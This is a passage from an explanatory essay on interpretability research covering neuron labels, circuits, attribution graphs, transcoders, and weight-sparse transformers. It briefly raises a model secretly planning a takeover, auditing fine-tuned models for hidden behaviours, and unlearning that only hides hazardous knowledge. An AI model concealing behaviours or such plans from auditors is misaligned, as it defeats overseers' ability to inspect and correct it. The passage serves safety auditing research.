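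In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), work from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap approach the question through neurons' outputs, using the Jacobian lens to find which words a neuron's fixed vector w makes more likely. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes "John" more likely both in a prompt about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who compared only the prompts would probably call the neuron polysemantic, although it makes the same contribution to both. Choi and colleagues' automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John".

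In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's general view but doesn't replicate his audits, because Shone and Dunlap measured what neurons add to the model's calculations, not the range of inputs that activate them. An auditor who saw the "John" neuron activate still couldn't tell from that alone whether the model was processing hacking tools or scripture.

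*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons chosen for their inputs and outputs usually detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. SAE features gave AuditBench's agent little help with hidden behaviours, so it would be valuable to compare neurons and SAE features on the same models.

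Neurons make up only the feed-forward part of a transformer. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes feed-forward components as already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expects researchers to need other methods for attention and for the vectors that pass between layers.

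## From single units to circuits

Even if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main meaning, labelling every neuron correctly might not be enough to explain a model's answers. An answer depends on how the activations of many neurons combine, which the labels don't describe.

### What a full set of labels leaves out

Suppose a company asks some customers "Do you want to keep your account?" and others "Do you want to cancel your account?" A small network takes each question and answer as input and outputs whether to close the account. Unit A is active when the question is about cancelling, and unit B is active when the customer answers "no".

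| Question | Reply | A | B | Does the network close the account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep? | yes | 0 | 0 | no |
| Keep? | no | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Cancel? | yes | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Cancel? | no | 1 | 1 | no |

Both units are easy to label, but neither predicts the decision on its own. If the four cases are equally common, the network closes half the accounts for which A is active and half of those for which it isn't, and the same is true of B. Together, A and B determine the decision. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or", because the result is "yes" when exactly one of the two conditions holds.

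Removing one unit could also mislead a researcher. With A fixed at zero, the network wrongly keeps the account in the third row open and wrongly closes the one in the fourth. The number of closed accounts stays the same, so a researcher who measured only the overall closing rate would find no effect.

Finding such pairs by testing all 47 billion pairs of neurons in GPT-2 XL would take about 1,500 years at one test per second. The model also has about 4.8 quadrillion groups of three neurons.

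Neel Nanda applies the objection to safety. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The example is far-fetched, but an auditor who checked the two neurons separately would have no reason to worry about either.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising MIT Technology Review's article on the essay). Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron can have a recognisable meaning while its part in the model's computations remains unknown. The same summary reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch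 and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier.

Combinations also matter because meaning depends on how concepts are arranged. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "cats chase dogs". If a network represented this sentence by adding up one vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, because the network needs some way to bind each word to its position.

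One solution is to give each position a vector too, and to multiply every number in a word's vector by every number in its position's vector. Let "cats" be (1, 0) and "dogs" be (0, 1), and let the subject position be (1, 0) and the object position (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become:

| Sentence | Sum of the word vectors | Sum of the word-position products |
|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
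| dogs chase cats | (1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

McCoy and colleagues fitted equations of this kind, with an added step that stretches and rotates the result, to the internal vectors of seven language models, including GPT-2 XL. Replacing the models' own vectors with those from the equations left the models' behaviour largely unchanged. The researchers could also edit the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

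At least some of these models seem to combine words and positions systematically, instead of having a separate feature for every word in every position, such as "cats as subject". Separate features would avoid the problem, but a network would need an enormous number of them. McCoy and colleagues found evidence against separate features: equations fitted without any sentence that had "scientist" as its subject still worked on such sentences. For a model that combines words and positions, an auditor with a list of active concepts such as "assistant", "user" and "deceive" would still have to find out who was deceiving whom.

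### Why combinations may be easier to find than they seem

Nobody has to test every pair blindly, because the network's weights are known. Also, a network has to compute any combination it uses, and it often does so in a neuron that somebody could label. No single weighted sum of A and B, compared with a threshold, gives the right decisions about the accounts. The sum would have to pass the threshold when either unit is active alone and then fall below it when both are active. With two more neurons, the network can do it:

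C = ReLU(A + B)

D = ReLU(A + B − 1)

closing score = C − 2D

In the four rows of the table, C is 0, 1, 1 and 2, and D is 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the closing score is 0, 1, 1 and 0. D has a clear meaning on its own because it is active only when a customer declines to cancel. But the researcher also needs its weight of −2 to know that it prevents the account from closing. The four units and their weights form a circuit that fully explains the decision.

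Cammarata treats the importance of combinations as an open question. His main reply to the objection, which thezvi quotes at length, is that understanding builds on itself. He compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle or crossword, where each part solved limits what the remaining parts can be. He even suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than isolating one broad concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller mechanisms. But he calls it "highly speculative" that studying a network's own mechanisms this way might be most of what researchers need.

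The account example partly supports him, because anyone who knows what A and B mean can work out the meanings of C and D from the weights. But in a transformer, each neuron adds to a token vector that all later layers take as input, so almost every neuron has some connection to every neuron in later layers. The weights alone therefore rule out few connections, and researchers also need to know which ones matter for a particular answer.

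### Testing the methods on a known machine

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested part-by-part study on a machine whose engineers knew what every part did. They applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early home computers and games consoles. The simulation recorded the state of each of the chip's roughly 3,500 transistors, which are tiny switches, without error. The chip's "behaviours" were starting up three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

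In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn. Slightly under half of these changes made no difference, and about as many stopped all three games. The rest stopped only some of the games, and a few stopped just one. The transistors needed for only one game belong to general-purpose parts, such as circuits that add numbers, which the games use differently. A researcher who knew nothing about the chip might wrongly conclude that it has transistors specifically for Donkey Kong.

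Jonas and Kording also compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as a neuroscientist might compare a brain cell's activity with what an animal sees. The activity of some transistors was strongly and specifically related to brightness, although they were only indirectly connected with it. Someone who labelled transistors by their correlations would call these brightness detectors. Jonas and Kording concluded that such methods reveal structure in the data but don't explain how the chip processes information.

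The comparison with neural networks has limits. A transistor is a simple switch that every program reuses, so there is little reason to expect it to have a meaning of its own, whereas neurons in trained networks often match human concepts, as Bau and colleagues found in AlexNet. The study also covered only three games, and testing more programs would soon have shown that the Donkey Kong transistors were not specific to that game.

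Still, the study shows that a researcher can end up with the wrong explanation even after recording the chip perfectly and removing each transistor one at a time. Engineers understand the chip by grouping transistors into logic gates, gates into adders and memory cells, and those into larger parts. People who study circuits in neural networks hope to find similar groupings.

### Tracing one answer through a model

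In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for drawing an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps a model takes to produce a single answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build one, and a companion paper applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's smaller models.

The method needs units whose connections are simple enough to follow. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* explains that each SAE feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so the resulting circuits can become too large to handle. A transcoder avoids this problem. Unlike an SAE, it learns to compute a feed-forward component's output from the component's input, using a few active features.

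Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. If x is the token's vector at layer ℓ, the strengths of the features there are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it passes a threshold, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The transcoder's estimate of the feed-forward output at layer ℓ adds up the contributions from that layer and all earlier ones:

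ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Training minimises the squared error between ŷ and the real output y, plus a sparsity penalty. For a feature with strength a and output weights of total length d, the penalty is

λ · tanh(c · d · a)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so strengthening an already strong feature adds almost nothing to the penalty. This should reduce the shrinkage that affects simpler SAEs. Because the formula includes d, training also can't reduce the penalty by shrinking a and lengthening the output weights.

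The researchers then replaced the model's feed-forward components with the transcoder. With the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original 18-layer test model on 50% of prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so on the other half the original was right and the replacement chose a different token.

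To study one prompt, researchers correct the replacement model by adding the transcoder's errors back in and holding the attention patterns (which tokens each token draws information from) at their values in the original model. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

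With these parts fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect of feature s on feature t = strength of s × weight from s to t

Suppose two features feed into a third. One has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5, and the other has a strength of 3 and a weight of −0.2. They contribute 2 and −0.6, for a total of 1.4. If the third feature's threshold is 1, it becomes active with a strength of 1.4. The graph contains the active features, the words of the prompt, the errors and the possible next tokens, and its arrows represent contributions like these.

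Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the features and arrows that most influence the answer. This typically removes nine tenths of the features and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, so a person has to group similar features and follow the main paths.

In one example, the test model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path led to features for producing that word's first letter in the right position, and then to features for saying "DAG". A list of active features would have included most of these, but it would not have shown which word supplied which letter.

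A graph describes the replacement model, so its explanation still needs testing on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues strengthened or weakened features in the original and checked whether later features and the answer changed as the graph predicted. The changes mostly matched the predictions.

In one such test, Claude had to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Time reports that features for the rhyming word were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The line ended in "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", and in "jaguar" when they suppressed the feature for the rhyme itself. The tracing therefore showed when the model chose the word and what the choice depended on, which nobody could have learned from the finished poem.

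### A circuit behind invented answers

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), gives one of the clearest examples of a flaw in the connections between units. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of features for declining to answer is active by default when a user asks a question. When the model recognises a name, features for known entities suppress this group, and the model answers.

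This usually works. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and answers that it doesn't know when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. To test the explanation, the researchers activated the known-entity features on the question about Batkin. The model then answered that he plays chess.

The circuit can misfire when the model recognises a name but has learned little else about the person. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, although the model apparently couldn't recall one of his papers. An auditor who checked the units separately would find nothing wrong, because Karpathy is a known person and the "can't answer" features do represent declining to answer. The fault is that recognising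 a name is enough to stop the model from declining.

This evidence is stronger than the evidence on "H-neurons", which predicted invented answers, but switching them off made the model slightly less accurate. In this experiment, the researchers identified a route from one group of units to another, and changing the activity along it produced the invented answer they expected. The result also suggests a remedy, which is to make the suppression depend on whether the model can recall the relevant fact. But the experiment doesn't show how many of a model's invented answers arise this way. For example, a model that has learned a false claim from its training text could repeat it without this misfire.

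Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies partly because the method worked on them. Even when it works, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation on short, simple prompts, according to Anthropic.

### What attribution graphs leave out

The largest omission is attention. A graph includes the information that moves from one token to another, but it can't show why the model moved that information, because the attention patterns are held fixed. In the "DAG" example, the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affected where the model directed its attention.

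Attention also brings back the problem of pairs. An attention head decides how much one token draws on another by multiplying a vector from the first with a vector from the second. If each vector is a sum of features, the result is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. For two features per token,

(q₁ + q₂) · (k₁ + k₂) = q₁·k₁ + q₁·k₂ + q₂·k₁ + q₂·k₂

With 100 features at each token there are 10,000 terms, and a large term may come from two features that seem unimportant separately. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use such interactions to explain attention patterns and add them to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* instead looks for the signals that cause a head to attend to a particular pair of tokens. The method needs only one run of the original model and no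 replacement model.

The graph also leaves the transcoder's error unexplained. It shows how much the error contributes to later features but not where the error comes from, so a path traced back to an error stops there.

A prompt's graph also leaves out inactive features, although their inactivity can affect the answer. The model answers the question about Michael Jordan partly because its "can't answer" features are suppressed, so those features don't appear in that prompt's graph. The researchers had to compare that prompt with one that activated them. Someone studying a single suspicious answer may not know which comparison to make.

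Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals. Their work makes it less likely that the method depends on something peculiar to Anthropic's models, but it doesn't fill these gaps.

### Circuits made of neurons

If neurons are good units, researchers may not need a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues note that the later steps of their method also work with ordinary feed-forward neurons, although they found transcoders gave simpler circuits. Arora and colleagues, at Stanford University and the research lab Transluce, built circuits from neurons in early 2026, using gradients to find the neurons that mattered for a task.

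On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, where a model must choose "are" rather than "is" after a plural subject, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's choice. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, such as going from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as the one from city to state, and could change the answer by steering them.

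A circuit of 100 neurons contains only 4,950 pairs, which researchers could test in an afternoon, while all of GPT-2 XL contains 47 billion. Tracing therefore makes the search for combinations manageable once somebody has chosen a behaviour to explain. It helps less with Nanda's pointed objects and socks. To trace a dangerous plan this way, an auditor would first need a prompt on which the model carries it out.

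Working with neurons also avoids the need to train a transcoder and the errors a transcoder introduces. But researchers can identify which neurons matter in a circuit without learning what those neurons do, so a person or another model still has to describe them. Researchers also have to handle attention separately, whichever units they choose for the feed-forward layers.

Shone and Dunlap report that models store facts across many neurons, though in a way that people can interpret, so someone looking for a fact in one neuron would probably miss most of it. They then examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and comparing neurons before and after the training helped show how. A model that fails a test of hazardous knowledge may therefore still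 have that knowledge.

### Training networks to have simpler circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained new networks instead of untangling a finished one. They forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task. They tested each candidate part by fixing every unit outside it at that unit's average activation.

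One task was to close quoted text in code with the right mark, single or double. The circuit relies on two neurons in an early layer. One is active on any quotation mark, and the other distinguishes double marks from single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find where the quotation began and copies the second neuron's information to the end, where the model produces the matching mark.

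Neither neuron could do the task alone, since one provides the position and the other the type. The researchers could see how the two combine because so few connections remained. For this task, they have something close to an engineer's description of an adder in a microprocessor, a short list of parts and connections that accounts for the behaviour.

The circuits in these sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser made the circuits easier to understand but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a tiny number for a language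 model.

In an Alignment Forum post about the work, the researchers say they don't expect to train the most advanced models this way. They hope eventually to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model in 2020, and learn general principles from it. Those principles might not hold for ordinary networks, since the training penalises the tangled computation that makes ordinary networks hard to understand. They also have early results on using sparse models to explain an existing ordinary model, which would be more directly useful to an auditor.

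### The cost of each explanation

Circuit research answers part of the argument from combinations. For some behaviours, researchers can now name the units involved, show how they affect one another and predict the effect of changing one. But each explanation covers only one behaviour, usually on very short prompts.

According to Time, Anthropic said in March 2025 that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits it found, even for prompts of tens of words. If each attempt takes three hours and one in four gives a useful explanation, each success takes 12 hours on average. Explaining 1,000 prompts would then take 12,000 hours, or 1,500 eight-hour working days. AI agents could reduce this time considerably, as they already write and test descriptions of neurons for Tigges and colleagues. But somebody would still have to check their explanations, and a long task by a modern agent involves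 far more text than these prompts.

Researchers would save the most work if one explanation covered many prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tried to find circuits that hold across prompts by reading the transcoder's weights directly. This worked for adding small numbers. Elsewhere, the weights were often harder to interpret than the graphs for single prompts, because many weights connect features that have no useful effect on each other in practice. If Cammarata is right that understanding compounds, each new circuit should take less work than the last, and researchers could test this by recording how long they spend on each one.
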